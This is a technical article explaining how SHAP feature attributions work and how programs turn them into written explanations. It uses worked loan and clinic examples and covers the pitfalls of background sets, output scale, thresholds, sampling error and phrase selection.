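# Turning SHAP values into sentences: how phrases are chosen from signed feature attributions, and whether readers can rely on them

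## SHAP values and the sentences made from them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model by giving each input a positive or negative number for its contribution to the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which is now popular for tabular data. Many systems turn the numbers into a sentence, such as "refused because debt is high, although income is above average", for readers who may never see the numbers themselves.

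A model here is a program that has learnt from past cases to predict a number for a new case. The facts it uses about each case are its features, such as a loan applicant's income, existing debt and number of missed payments. Its prediction might be the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). A feature attribution divides one prediction among the features. SHAP values are signed attributions, so a positive value means the feature raised the model's output and a negative value means the feature lowered it.

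A prediction's SHAP values add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of an apartment with a predicted price of €300,000, when the average prediction for all apartments is €310,000. In the chapter's breakdown of the −€10,000 difference, the nearby park contributes +€30,000, the area of 50 square metres +€10,000, the second floor €0, and a ban on cats −€50,000.

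### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the feature values of one case, and the amount divided is the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction.

Applying the rule requires knowing what the model would output if only some of the features were known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a background set, the cases whose average output serves as the point of comparison. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in a group $S$ keep their values from the case being explained and the remaining features take values from the background set. If the group is empty, $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average output over the background set, called the base value.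 If the group contains every feature, $v(S)$ is the model's prediction for the case.

A feature's contribution is the change in $v$ when it joins the group, and that change can depend on which features are already there. An invented model of apartment prices has two features, a garden and a lift. The base value is 200 (in thousands of euros), the average output is 220 with only the garden known and 210 with only the lift known, and the prediction with both is 250. If the garden joins first, it adds 20 and the lift then adds 30. If the lift joins first, it adds 10 and the garden then adds 40. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both, which gives 30 for the garden and 20 for the lift.

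With $p$ features there are $p!$ possible orders, and the Shapley value of feature $j$ is its average contribution over all of them:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ that leaves out feature $j$. The bracket is the change from adding $j$ to $S$. The fraction in front weights that change by the proportion of feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

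One property of these values matters more than any other for writing sentences from them. Within any single order, the changes lead from the base value to the prediction with nothing left over. Their averages must do the same:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_j$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for the case $x$, and $\phi_0$ is the base value. The base value plus all the SHAP values equals the prediction, a property called additivity. Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy". *Shapley Values* calls it "efficiency" and uses "additivity" for a different rule, about combining two games.

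Lundberg and Lee also showed that, among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of this kind, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. Missingness requires that an absent feature receive an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution increases or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are. This result is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an improvised way of dividing the prediction among features. But it does not determine how to fill in the unknown features, and different choices of $v$ lead to different Shapley values.

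The choice of background set can change the explanation of the same prediction. In another example from *Shapley Values*, a model estimates the probability that a penguin is female at 0.21. When the background set is all the penguins in the data, whose average is 0.51, most of the penguin's features point towards male, while bill length points most strongly towards female. When the background set includes only penguins of its own species, body weight becomes the main reason for the low probability.

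The computation needed for exact values grows quickly, because every additional feature doubles the number of groups. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents TreeSHAP, which computes the exact values in a manageable time for models built from decision trees. LIME, an earlier method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case and uses the simple model's weights as the attributions.

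### An invented loan refusal

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the probability of default and refuses any applicant whose estimate is above 0.30. The model is additive, meaning that each feature adds its own amount to the estimate regardless of the other features. The order in which features become known therefore doesn't change their contributions, provided that the values filled in for unknown features don't depend on the known ones. A feature's SHAP value is then the amount it adds for a given applicant minus the average amount it adds over the background set.

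The base value is 0.20, and the applicant's SHAP values are these:

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Debt band (0 to 4) | 4 | +0.14 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.09 |
| Income | 52,000 | −0.05 |
| Time in current job | 1 year | +0.03 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 years | −0.02 |
| Number of cards | not needed here | +0.01 |

By additivity the output is

0.20 + 0.14 + 0.09 − 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.40

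and the lender refuses. Since the output is a probability of default, a positive SHAP value is bad news for the applicant. The debt band, the missed payments, the short time in the job and the number of cards are supporting features, because they push towards the refusal that the text has to explain. Income and the age of the oldest account are opposing features.

A program could produce the following sentence from the table:

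"We refused your application mainly because your debt is in the highest band and you missed two payments, although your income of 52,000 counted in your favour."

The sentence names three of the six features and gives the direction of each one's contribution. Only the word "mainly" and the order of the reasons indicate the sizes of the contributions. The sentence omits the base value and the threshold of 0.30.

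Real systems produce similar sentences. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, wrote a short program that puts the supporting features first and adds the opposing ones as a caveat. In their printed example, a model predicts that a telephone customer will change provider. The first sentence attributes this to a month-to-month contract, a fibre-optic connection, a lack of technical support and above-average monthly charges of 96.05. The second adds that below-average total charges of 1740.70 counted against the prediction. The researchers ran the texts through a grammar checker, but the phrase "their Tech Support is no" remained.

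### Why anyone wants text

SHAP values usually appear in a chart with a coloured bar or arrow for each feature, which some readers find hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the European data-protection law (GDPR), one participant called the SHAP plot "too difficult for me", and the study records the view that plain written text would probably suit an average consumer better. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that industrial practitioners found the raw SHAP values unhelpful and skipped the detailed breakdown to look for the recommendation. The developers dropped the raw values and decided to open each explanation with a one-sentence summary.

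The most direct comparison of text and chart comes from Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They asked 68 people without data-science training about a model's credit decisions, showing each question once with a SHAP plot and once with a text that a language model had written from the SHAP values. When respondents had to pick the one-sentence summary that best explained the decision, 83.8% chose correctly with the text and 33.8% with the plot. The gap was smaller when they judged the likely effect of changing two features, at 64.7% against 48.5%. When they matched a statement to the explanation, the scores were 67.6% and 61.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The large gap on the summary question may be partly due to the study's design, because the language model was instructed to end each text with a summary,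 which gave readers of the text an advantage on that question.

Other studies mostly measure what readers think of the explanations. Laypeople in *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reported the clearest gain in understanding when text accompanied the chart, and a larger gain when the text suited their background. The clinical experts in *CHiRPE* (2026) rated plots of symptoms combined with a narrative summary most interpretable, ahead of the standard SHAP bar plots. Both results favour combining text with a graphic, but they are not evidence that text should replace the graphic.

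The charts are not always hard to read, either. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 818 participants, most of them non-experts, about a loan model with five features. Participants had to identify the model's decision, the most influential feature and the features that pushed towards yes or no. Two kinds of SHAP chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot, scored 39.7 and 38.7 on average. LIME's display scored 41.2, and two displays from which readers had to infer each feature's influence scored about 23 and 24. These participants had a tutorial first and only five bars to read, whereas the credit data that Martens and colleagues used describe an applicant by twenty features. Much of the difficulty probably comes from the number of bars and the lack of any introduction. The surveys did not test pure text, so they cannot show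 whether a sentence would have done better. Perceived understanding correlated only weakly with actual understanding (r = 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement), which is a reason to distrust readers' own reports of how well they understand.

The case for text looks stronger when a model has very many features, but someone still has to choose which ones to show. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* notes that a bar plot becomes unwieldy beyond a hundred features, and in it the researcher Kalyan Veeramachaneni argues that natural language frees designers from having to make that choice. However, *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from his own group that selects a fixed number of features with the largest absolute SHAP values and passes only those to the language model that writes the text. A sentence that covered a hundred features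 would be as unwieldy as the plot, and readers of a fluent sentence are less likely to notice what is missing.

### Matching the SHAP values and being true of the model

There are two different ways for a sentence like the one in the loan example to be wrong.

A text written from SHAP values can misreport them. If the lender's letter listed the income of 52,000 among the reasons for refusal, it would reverse a sign. If it gave the number of cards as the main reason, it would get the order wrong. A text is faithful to the attributions if it gives the features, values, signs and order of the SHAP output correctly. Anyone who has the table can check this line by line. A sample text that Martens and colleagues print fails the check because it describes the applicant as living in their own house, while the applicant's record lists the housing as rented.

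A sentence can also match the SHAP values exactly and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness to the model means that the text is true of how the model behaves. That depends partly on whether the SHAP values describe this behaviour well, which readers cannot check from the table alone.

The word "accuracy" often obscures the difference between matching the attributions and describing the model correctly. Zytek and colleagues define a text's accuracy as its agreement with the original explanation, and their automatic grader marks a text down for a wrong value or direction. This is a sensible test of faithfulness to the attributions, but a text with full marks could still mislead readers about the model.

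Attributions depend on choices that the sentences made from them rarely mention. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, including the point of comparison and the treatment of unknown features. Suppose that missed payments and high debt tend to occur together. One version of SHAP fills in an unknown debt band from any applicant in the background set, even if the resulting combination hardly ever occurs. Another uses only applicants who resemble the current one in the known features, so its values also reflect what one feature reveals about another. The two versions are certain to agree only if the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below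 0.5 (1 would mean an identical ranking of the features, 0 no relation). The comparison covers different methods, not only versions of SHAP, but it means that a text can reproduce one method's ranking exactly while another method would have given different reasons.

The choice of background set matters even for the simple loan model. Suppose the lender used only refused applicants as the background set, and their average output was 0.45. The same applicant's SHAP values would then add up to −0.05 instead of +0.20, and some of the signs could change. The program would write a different sentence about the same decision. Both sentences could match their SHAP values perfectly, but an applicant who did not know the background set could not tell from either one whom she was being compared with.

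## What a positive or negative value says

The letter in the invented loan example said that the applicant's income of 52,000 "counted in your favour", because the income had a SHAP value of −0.05. The same income could receive a positive value for the same model and applicant if SHAP used a different background set or divided a different form of the output among the features. When a program estimates SHAP values from samples, sampling error can also change the sign of a small value.

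### The comparison group

Suppose that income enters the lender's model linearly, and that each additional 1,000 of income lowers the estimated probability of default by 0.01. For a linear model with independent features, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive the Shapley value of feature $j$ as

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-E[X_j])$$

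Here $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_j$ is the applicant's value, and $E[X_j]$ is the average value in the background set. If all applicants earn 47,000 on average, an income of 52,000 has a SHAP value of −0.01 × (52 − 47) = −0.05. If the background set contains only approved applicants, who earn 60,000 on average, the same income has a SHAP value of −0.01 × (52 − 60) = +0.08. The coefficient is negative in both cases, so a higher income always lowers the model's output, which favors the applicant. The sign of the SHAP value shows only whether this applicant's income is above or below the average.

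Kumar and colleagues connect this to research on how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect an answer that fits the comparison they had in mind. With Shapley values, the question is "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no real case with that output. If half of the applicants have an estimate of 0.05 and the other half 0.35, the average is 0.20, but no applicant has an estimate near it.

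Another method compares the applicant with one reference case at a time. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP values for a background set are the average of the SHAP values against each case in it. A single SHAP value can therefore combine positive and negative results. If half of the background set earns 30,000 and the other half 64,000, the average income is still 47,000. The income of 52,000 still receives −0.05, which is the average of −0.22 against the lower earners and +0.12 against the higher earners.

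*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses the example of a model that adds up its inputs. When the background is a single case with all inputs at zero, each input's SHAP value equals the input. When the background is 100 random cases with values between 0 and 10, the SHAP value for an input of 3 would change from +3 to about −2. Zeros seem the natural choice here only because we know how the model works, and with a real model we usually don't.

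*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the background set should depend on the question being asked. In its example, a feature appears "protective" against rejection when the background is the training data. The paper proposes using counterfactual cases, which receive the opposite decision, as the background instead. If an applicant asks why she was refused when others were not, approved applicants seem a better comparison than all applicants, although a lender also has to consider which comparison groups credit law allows.

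It can be hard to tell which sign is right. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) examined a model of patient mortality in which old age usually had a positive SHAP value. With a background set in which 8.8% of cases had the rarer outcome, the researchers marked fourteen values, across several features, that ran against the general trend. Eleven of them disappeared when the background contained equal numbers of both outcomes. The researchers regard this as an improvement, but a value that fits the trend is not necessarily more accurate, and they accept that an odd value may reflect something unusual about a patient.

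*RelShap* (2026) maintains that the choice of reference data makes a negligible difference as long as the data have the same distribution as the model's training data, and that problems arise when the distribution shifts or someone manipulates it. Two large, representative samples of applicants should therefore give similar signs. The sign reversed in the income example because approved applicants are not a representative sample.

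### Features the model ignores

The way SHAP fills in unknown features can also affect the sign. If it uses only cases that resemble the applicant, even a feature that the model ignores can receive a positive or negative value. If a model ignores age but uses the length of an applicant's credit history, for example, age would probably still receive a nonzero value, because older applicants tend to have longer histories. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this is desirable. Such values can help uncover indirect discrimination, but a letter saying "your age counted against you" would mislead an applicant who took it to mean that the model had used her age.

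With this version of SHAP, even adding a duplicate column can reverse the sign of a feature's value, although the model can make the same predictions as before. Suppose feature B lowers the output by 3 when it is the first feature known, and raises it by 4 when feature A is already known. If A and B are the only features, B's Shapley value is (−3 + 4)/2 = +0.5. If the data also includes an exact copy of B, then B contributes nothing whenever its copy comes first, and the formula that Kumar and colleagues give for this situation yields −3/3 + 4/6 ≈ −0.33.

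Filling in unknown features from the whole background set avoids both problems, but it creates unrealistic combinations that can be used to manipulate the explanations. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on unrealistic ones, which made the explanations look fair.

### The scale of the output

A feature's SHAP value can have different signs depending on whether the classifier's output is expressed as a probability $p$, as the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or as a yes/no decision. This can happen even though the log-odds and the probability rise together, and the decision changes from no to yes when they cross a threshold.

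Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that whether a SHAP value is positive can depend on which model output it explains. Their example has two independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0 and a coefficient of 1, in a model whose average log-odds are positive. A feature exactly at its mean has a SHAP value of 0 when the output is the log-odds, but a positive value when the output is the probability or the yes/no decision.

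The difference comes from uncertainty. The probability curve flattens as it approaches 1, so when a feature is unknown, its low values reduce the average probability more than its high values increase it. Learning the feature's value removes some of this uncertainty, so the average probability rises even if the value is typical.

When a feature is slightly below its mean, its SHAP value can be negative for the log-odds but positive for the probability and the decision. Suppose the average log-odds are 1, the two features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the decision is yes when the log-odds are at least 0. If the more variable feature is 0.1 below its mean and the other is at its mean, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give the more variable feature a value of −0.10 in log-odds, about +0.05 in probability and about +0.23 for the decision.

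They also simulated a million cases for each of several settings and counted how often the signs differed. These are the results when the average log-odds are 0:

| Standard deviations of the two features | Log-odds and probability | Probability and decision | Log-odds and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% | 21.63% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |

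Real data would give different rates, but the middle row is probably the closest to an ordinary classifier. With the values in the bottom row, the model would give nearly everyone a probability close to 0 or 1.

The scale can also change which feature should be described with the word "mainly". In Kumar and Chandran's credit example, a bank accepts an applicant if the log-odds are above 0, and both features contribute +0.1. One varies widely between applicants, while the other hardly ever changes the log-odds by more than 0.1. The two are equally important on the log-odds scale, but the variable feature matters more to the decision, because once its contribution is known to be +0.1, the other is very unlikely to prevent acceptance.

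Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output is in use, which is the probability if the bank is estimating default rates and the decision if it is accepting or rejecting people. This seems right, but SHAP values for a yes/no decision jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations.

A simpler mistake is to lose track of which outcome the output describes. If the lender's program computed SHAP values for the probability of repayment instead of default, the base value would be 0.80, the prediction would be 0.60, and the value for the debt band would be −0.14. Every other SHAP value would also change sign. A template that always turns a positive value into "counted against you" would then get every direction wrong.

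### The decision threshold

SHAP values are measured from the base value, not from the threshold used to make a decision. Suppose a clinic calls in every patient whose estimated risk of a disease is above 0.10. If the base value is 0.20 and one patient's estimate is 0.15, her SHAP values add up to −0.05, but the clinic still calls her in. The values might be −0.07 for her age, −0.02 for her blood pressure and +0.04 for smoking.

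A program that looks for supporting features would find only the smoking, and might write, "We called you in because you smoke, although your age and blood pressure lowered your risk." This sentence gives the direction of each feature's effect correctly, but the patient would reasonably conclude that her risk was above average, when it is below. The clinic called her in because its threshold is low enough to include even a patient of average risk.

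The reverse happens to some approved applicants. In the loan example, the base value is 0.20 and the lender refuses anyone above 0.30. It would therefore approve an applicant with an estimate of 0.25, even though the applicant's SHAP values add up to +0.05, which points toward refusal. In general, the total points away from the decision whenever the output lies between the base value and the threshold.

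One solution is to use a background set of people whom the clinic did not call in. Their estimates are all at or below 0.10, so the SHAP values of anyone it does call in must add up to a positive number. Another is to explain the yes/no decision instead of the risk estimate. The base value is then the proportion of the background set that the clinic would call in, and the values for a patient it calls in add up to 1 minus that proportion, which cannot be negative. Single features can still have negative values in both cases. It may be easiest to tell the patient that her risk is 15%, the average is 20%, and the clinic calls in everyone above 10%.

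### Sampling error

Even with the background set and scale settled, the computed sign can be wrong. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists three sources of randomness: the groups of features the program samples, the background cases it uses to fill in the unknown features, and the training of the model. An exact method such as TreeSHAP removes only the first.

SHAP values can vary much more from one background sample to another when the samples are small. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) measured this variation using intensive-care records. For age, the variance measure fell from 153.31 with 100 background cases to 22.16 with 500 and 11.21 with 1,000. For lactate (a blood measurement), it fell from 22.63 to 3.05. The study did not count changes of sign, but these are most likely for features whose SHAP values are close to zero.

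A sampled SHAP value is the average of many changes in the model's output, measured using randomly chosen feature groups. With enough samples, it is approximately normally distributed around the true value, and the spread of the changes gives its standard error. To account for the random choice of groups, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use these standard errors to test whether the feature with the largest value really is the most important, then continue down the ranking until a test fails.

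They applied the method to neural networks trained on five datasets, including German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. For each dataset, they chose 30 cases and computed each case's SHAP values 50 times. On German Credit, with an allowed error rate of 5%, even the top feature was unconfirmed in more than a quarter of the cases, and the median number of confirmed ranks was one. Such a computation would often not support the order in a letter that ranks four reasons by importance.

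These tests concern ranks, but the same standard errors can also show whether a sign is reliable. In the loan example, the number of cards had a SHAP value of +0.01. If its standard error were 0.008, the 95% interval would run from about −0.006 to +0.026, so it would be unclear whether the number of cards raised or lowered the estimate. With the same standard error, the debt band's value of +0.14 would be clearly positive. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so about two and a half times as many samples would settle the sign for the cards if the value stayed at +0.01, but such a small contribution hardly justifies the extra sampling.

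### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often compare the output of several attribution methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often found that methods disagreed about the same prediction. Nineteen considered it a disagreement when methods gave a top feature opposite signs. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial, and would trust the prediction only with the first explanation.

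Krishna and colleagues define sign agreement as the proportion of the top $k$ features that appear in both explanations' top $k$ with the same sign. A low score can therefore mean that the explanations give features opposite signs or that they have different top features. On photographs, with regions of the image as features, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates the values from sampled groups of features) shared 95% of their top regions and had a sign agreement of 92%. So only about 3% of the top regions appeared in both explanations with opposite signs.

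The methods agreed less on tabular data. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features, few enough for Krishna and colleagues to compute the SHAP values from all 128 possible groups of features. SHAP still disagreed with the other methods on this dataset, so sampling error in the SHAP values cannot explain that disagreement.

Opposite signs don't always mean that one method is wrong, because the methods can be answering different questions. Some of them report the slope of the model's output, which is how the output would change if the feature increased slightly. In the linear income example, the slope is negative for everybody. The SHAP value is negative for an applicant who earns 52,000 but +0.07 for one who earns 40,000, because that income is below the average of 47,000. Both signs are correct. (Neither tells an applicant which change would reverse the decision.)

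When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the participants' reasons for preferring one concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky for a program that writes explanations, because it would tend to remove the surprising signs, which are the most likely to reveal a fault in the model.

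Agreement between methods is not strong evidence either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain them. Then they altered the features inside the language model, GPT-2 Small, and measured how much this changed its likelihood of producing "wonderful" rather than "awful".

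For SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences, the size of a feature's value correlated weakly with the size of its measured effect, at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The signed values did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed much better with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80) than with the measured effects.

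The poor result for direction may come mostly from the averaging. For the linear classifier, a feature's averaged SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average values in the test and background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference could be little more than chance. The classifier's raw weights, which don't depend on a background set, predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

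SHAP values for single sentences, which are closer to what an explanatory text would use, matched the direction of the effect better than averaged values did. Among the features active in a sentence, they correlated weakly with the direction, at 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values. However, the SHAP values were computed for the classifiers, while the effects were measured in the language model, so a mismatch does not prove that the values misdescribed the classifiers. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested only one model and one task. Their results are a good reason to test direction separately from importance, but they don't show how often a sentence about a loan would state the wrong direction.

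### Checks before printing a direction

A program that turns signs into words can detect most of these problems before a reader sees the text. It should make at least the following checks.

1. It should store the background set, the output scale and the outcome together with the SHAP values, and write nothing if any of them is missing.
2. It should confirm that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the number in the text. If the text gives a probability of 0.40 but the base value is −1.39, the values are probably in log-odds, since −1.39 is the log-odds of 0.20.
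3. It should check whether the output lies between the base value and the threshold. If so, the text has to mention both the average and the threshold, or the program should use another background set.
4. It should repeat the computation with new samples of feature groups and background cases, and state a direction only if the resulting interval excludes zero. A minimum size is useful too, because an exact value of +0.001 has a certain sign but isn't worth a phrase.
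5. It should recompute the values for each comparison group that the reader might reasonably have in mind. If the sign changes, the text should name the group it uses or leave the feature out.
6. It should replace the feature's value with values from the background set, keep everything else about the applicant the same, and see whether the output moves on average in the direction that the SHAP value implies. If it moves the other way, the feature's effect depends on the other features, and a simple "in your favour" is too strong.

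In the loan example, the number of cards would probably fail the fourth check. Income would fail the fifth if the applicant might be comparing herself with approved applicants. The letter could still mention income if it stated the comparison: "Your income of 52,000, which is above the average for all applicants, lowered our estimate of your risk."

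## Choosing the features and the phrases

A program can turn a table of SHAP values into a sentence like the lender's in seven steps. Few real systems carry out all seven, and a missing or faulty step probably explains several odd sentences in published examples.

1. Align the signs, so that a positive value always supports the outcome that the text states.
2. Add up the values of all the columns that encode one category.
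3. Drop every feature whose total is below a cut-off.
4. Rank the remaining features by absolute size and keep the first few.
5. Split these into supporting and opposing features.
6. Choose a phrase for each feature according to its value and its sign.
7. Order the clauses and join them, or print a fallback text if no feature on the list supports the outcome.

### From SHAP values to a short list

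Let $\phi_j$ be the SHAP value of column $j$, and let $s$ be +1 if a higher output makes the stated outcome more likely and −1 if less likely. The aligned value is $s\,\phi_j$. The lender's model estimates the probability of default, so $s$ is +1 in a refusal letter and −1 in an approval letter. If a model has a separate score for every possible outcome, the program can explain the score of the stated outcome, and $s$ is then always +1. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) does this for image classifiers. Its features are shapes that a program finds in the picture, such as circles or long thin regions, and each SHAP value measures a shape's effect on the score of one class.

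A missed alignment can be hard to spot in the finished text. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the group's telephone-customer program. In one of the printed texts, the model predicts that a customer with a two-year contract will stay with the company. The text gives two reasons against this prediction, that the contract is not month-to-month and that the customer does not pay by electronic check. In the group's later example, a month-to-month contract is a reason for leaving. The two texts come from different models and different customers, so both could be right, but a reversed sign in the earlier one seems more likely.

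The same text shows why the second step is necessary. Many models accept only numbers, so programmers often replace a category with one yes/no column for each option. These are called dummy columns, and the method is called one-hot encoding. A two-year contract puts a 1 in the "two year" column and a 0 in the "month-to-month" and "one year" columns, and each column gets its own SHAP value. That is how the text could list the two-year contract as a reason for staying and the absence of a month-to-month contract as a point against it, when both describe the same contract. Adding up the columns gives the contract one value and one sign:

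$$A_g=\sum_{j\in g}s\,\phi_j$$

Here $g$ is the set of columns made from one original feature. For an ordinary numerical feature it contains a single column.

Rossberg and colleagues considered adding up the columns' SHAP values and expected this to make the texts more accessible but less faithful. The totals still account for the whole difference between the prediction and the base value. But the text no longer shows which column had the effect, and the total is not always the value that SHAP would give the contract as a single feature. Suppose the output rises by 1 only when two dummy columns and a third feature are all known. Each of the three then has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two columns add up to 2/3. If SHAP treats the two columns as one feature, that feature and the third one each get 1/2. In an additive model like the lender's, the two methods give the same result. Where the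 software allows it, computing SHAP values for whole categories is better. It also avoids running the model on customers who have two contracts at once.

The third step removes features whose attributions are too small to mention. The cut-off can be a fixed amount or a share of the total absolute attribution $T=\sum_g|A_g|$. If all of an applicant's values are tiny, a cut-off of 5% of $T$ still leaves a "main reason" that may have moved her estimate by only half a percentage point. A fixed cut-off of 0.02 could leave her with no reasons at all, which is honest provided that there is a fallback text. Applying both seems sensible. The columns of a category have to be added together before the cut-off is applied, because five columns can have a large total even if each one is below the cut-off.

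The describe() function in iBreakDown, a package for the statistical language R, uses a threshold to choose how to describe the prediction, not to remove features. Its source code, published as *Generates Textual Explanations for Predictive Models*, divides the distance between the prediction and the base value by the base value. If the result is above 0.15, the text calls the prediction higher or lower than average, and otherwise it calls the prediction close to average. This test fails when the base value is negative, as it often is for log-odds. With a base value of −1.39, for example, the result can never exceed 0.15, so the program would describe every prediction as close to average.

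The documentation from ModelOriented, the package's publisher, distinguishes two kinds of near-average prediction. In one, no feature matters much, and in the other, important features cancel each other out. The distinction is useful because an applicant with +0.14 for debt and −0.13 for income is unusual, even though her estimate is almost exactly average. But the code prints the same wording for both kinds.

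Most systems rank features by the absolute size of their SHAP values. *FIRE* (2025), a system that explains recommendations, takes the features with the largest absolute values and replaces them with readable descriptions before a language model writes the text. Prabhakaran and colleagues instead add up the values for each type of shape in a picture, discard every type whose total is not positive, and keep at most three of the rest. The resulting sentences therefore leave out negative evidence. If the circles add 0.30 to the score and the rectangles take away 0.28, the reader learns only about the circles. Another template in the same paper mentions negative evidence, so the method does not require this omission.

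The result can also depend on whether the program ranks the features before or after it splits them into supporting and opposing groups. If it keeps the two largest features in the loan example and then splits them, the letter contains the debt band and the missed payments but not the caveat about income. If it splits first and then keeps two supporting features and one opposing feature, the caveat stays. The second method can include a small opposing feature in place of a larger supporting one. For a refusal letter that is probably worth it, since the applicant would otherwise not learn that anything counted in her favour.

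Rossberg and colleagues avoid most of this selection in their later program by choosing five features before they train the model, partly for how well people understand them. The text can then mention every feature the model uses.

### The four phrases

Each clause makes two claims about a feature. One is that its value is high or low, and the other is that it supports or opposes the outcome. For a loan refusal this gives four phrases:

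| Value | Supports the refusal | Opposes the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| High | "because debt is high" | "although income is high" |
| Low | "because income is low" | "although debt is low" |

The program takes "high" or "low" from the applicant's record and "because" or "although" from the aligned SHAP value. It must not infer one from the other. If it wrote "high" for every positive aligned SHAP value, it would describe a high debt correctly, but an applicant with a low income could read "because income is high".

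The phrase "because income is high" can also be correct. If a high income raises the model's risk estimate for some people, the program should print the phrase for them.

"High" needs a point of comparison, and the obvious choice is the average of the background set, because SHAP already uses that set. With a different reference, the sentence can get the effect backwards. In the earlier example of a linear income effect, the average income is 47,000. Suppose the median is 41,000 because a few people earn a great deal. An applicant who earns 44,000 has a SHAP value of −0.01 × (44 − 47) = +0.03, which supports a refusal. If her income were compared with the median, the explanation would be that she was refused because her income is high. Comparing it with the background average avoids this error, because the sign changes there in a linear model. In other models, the sign can change at a different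 point, or at different points for different applicants. It is safer in those cases to give the figure without an adjective, as in "your income of 44,000 counted against you".

Rossberg and colleagues compare each numerical value with the feature's mean. In the caveat about the telephone customer, this gives the phrase "Total Charges of 1740.70 are less than average", which is clumsy but contains both the value and the comparison.

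Such phrases are reliable only if the numbers behind them are correct. *Improving Explanations* describes monthly charges of 165.83 as "less than average", while the later paper describes monthly charges of 96.05 as above average. Both papers use the same public data, so at least one of these statements must be wrong. Another text in the earlier paper gives a tenure of 6487.79, which would be more than 500 years if the unit is months. The researchers had standardised the numerical features (put them on a common scale) before training, and an error in converting them back could explain both figures. A program should print values from the original record, never from the columns prepared for the model.

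An adjective can also be wrong when a program groups several things under one name. In MorphoSHAP, the size word for a type of shape comes from the largest shape of that type in the picture, regardless of its contribution. Suppose a small circle adds 0.30 to the score and a large circle subtracts 0.05. The total for circles is +0.25, so the program writes that a "large circular structure" supports the prediction, although the large circle lowered the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues say their fixed rules guarantee text that is faithful to the SHAP values. The rules do prevent invented shapes, but they can still attach the wrong size to a real one.

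### Categories, missing values and words for strength

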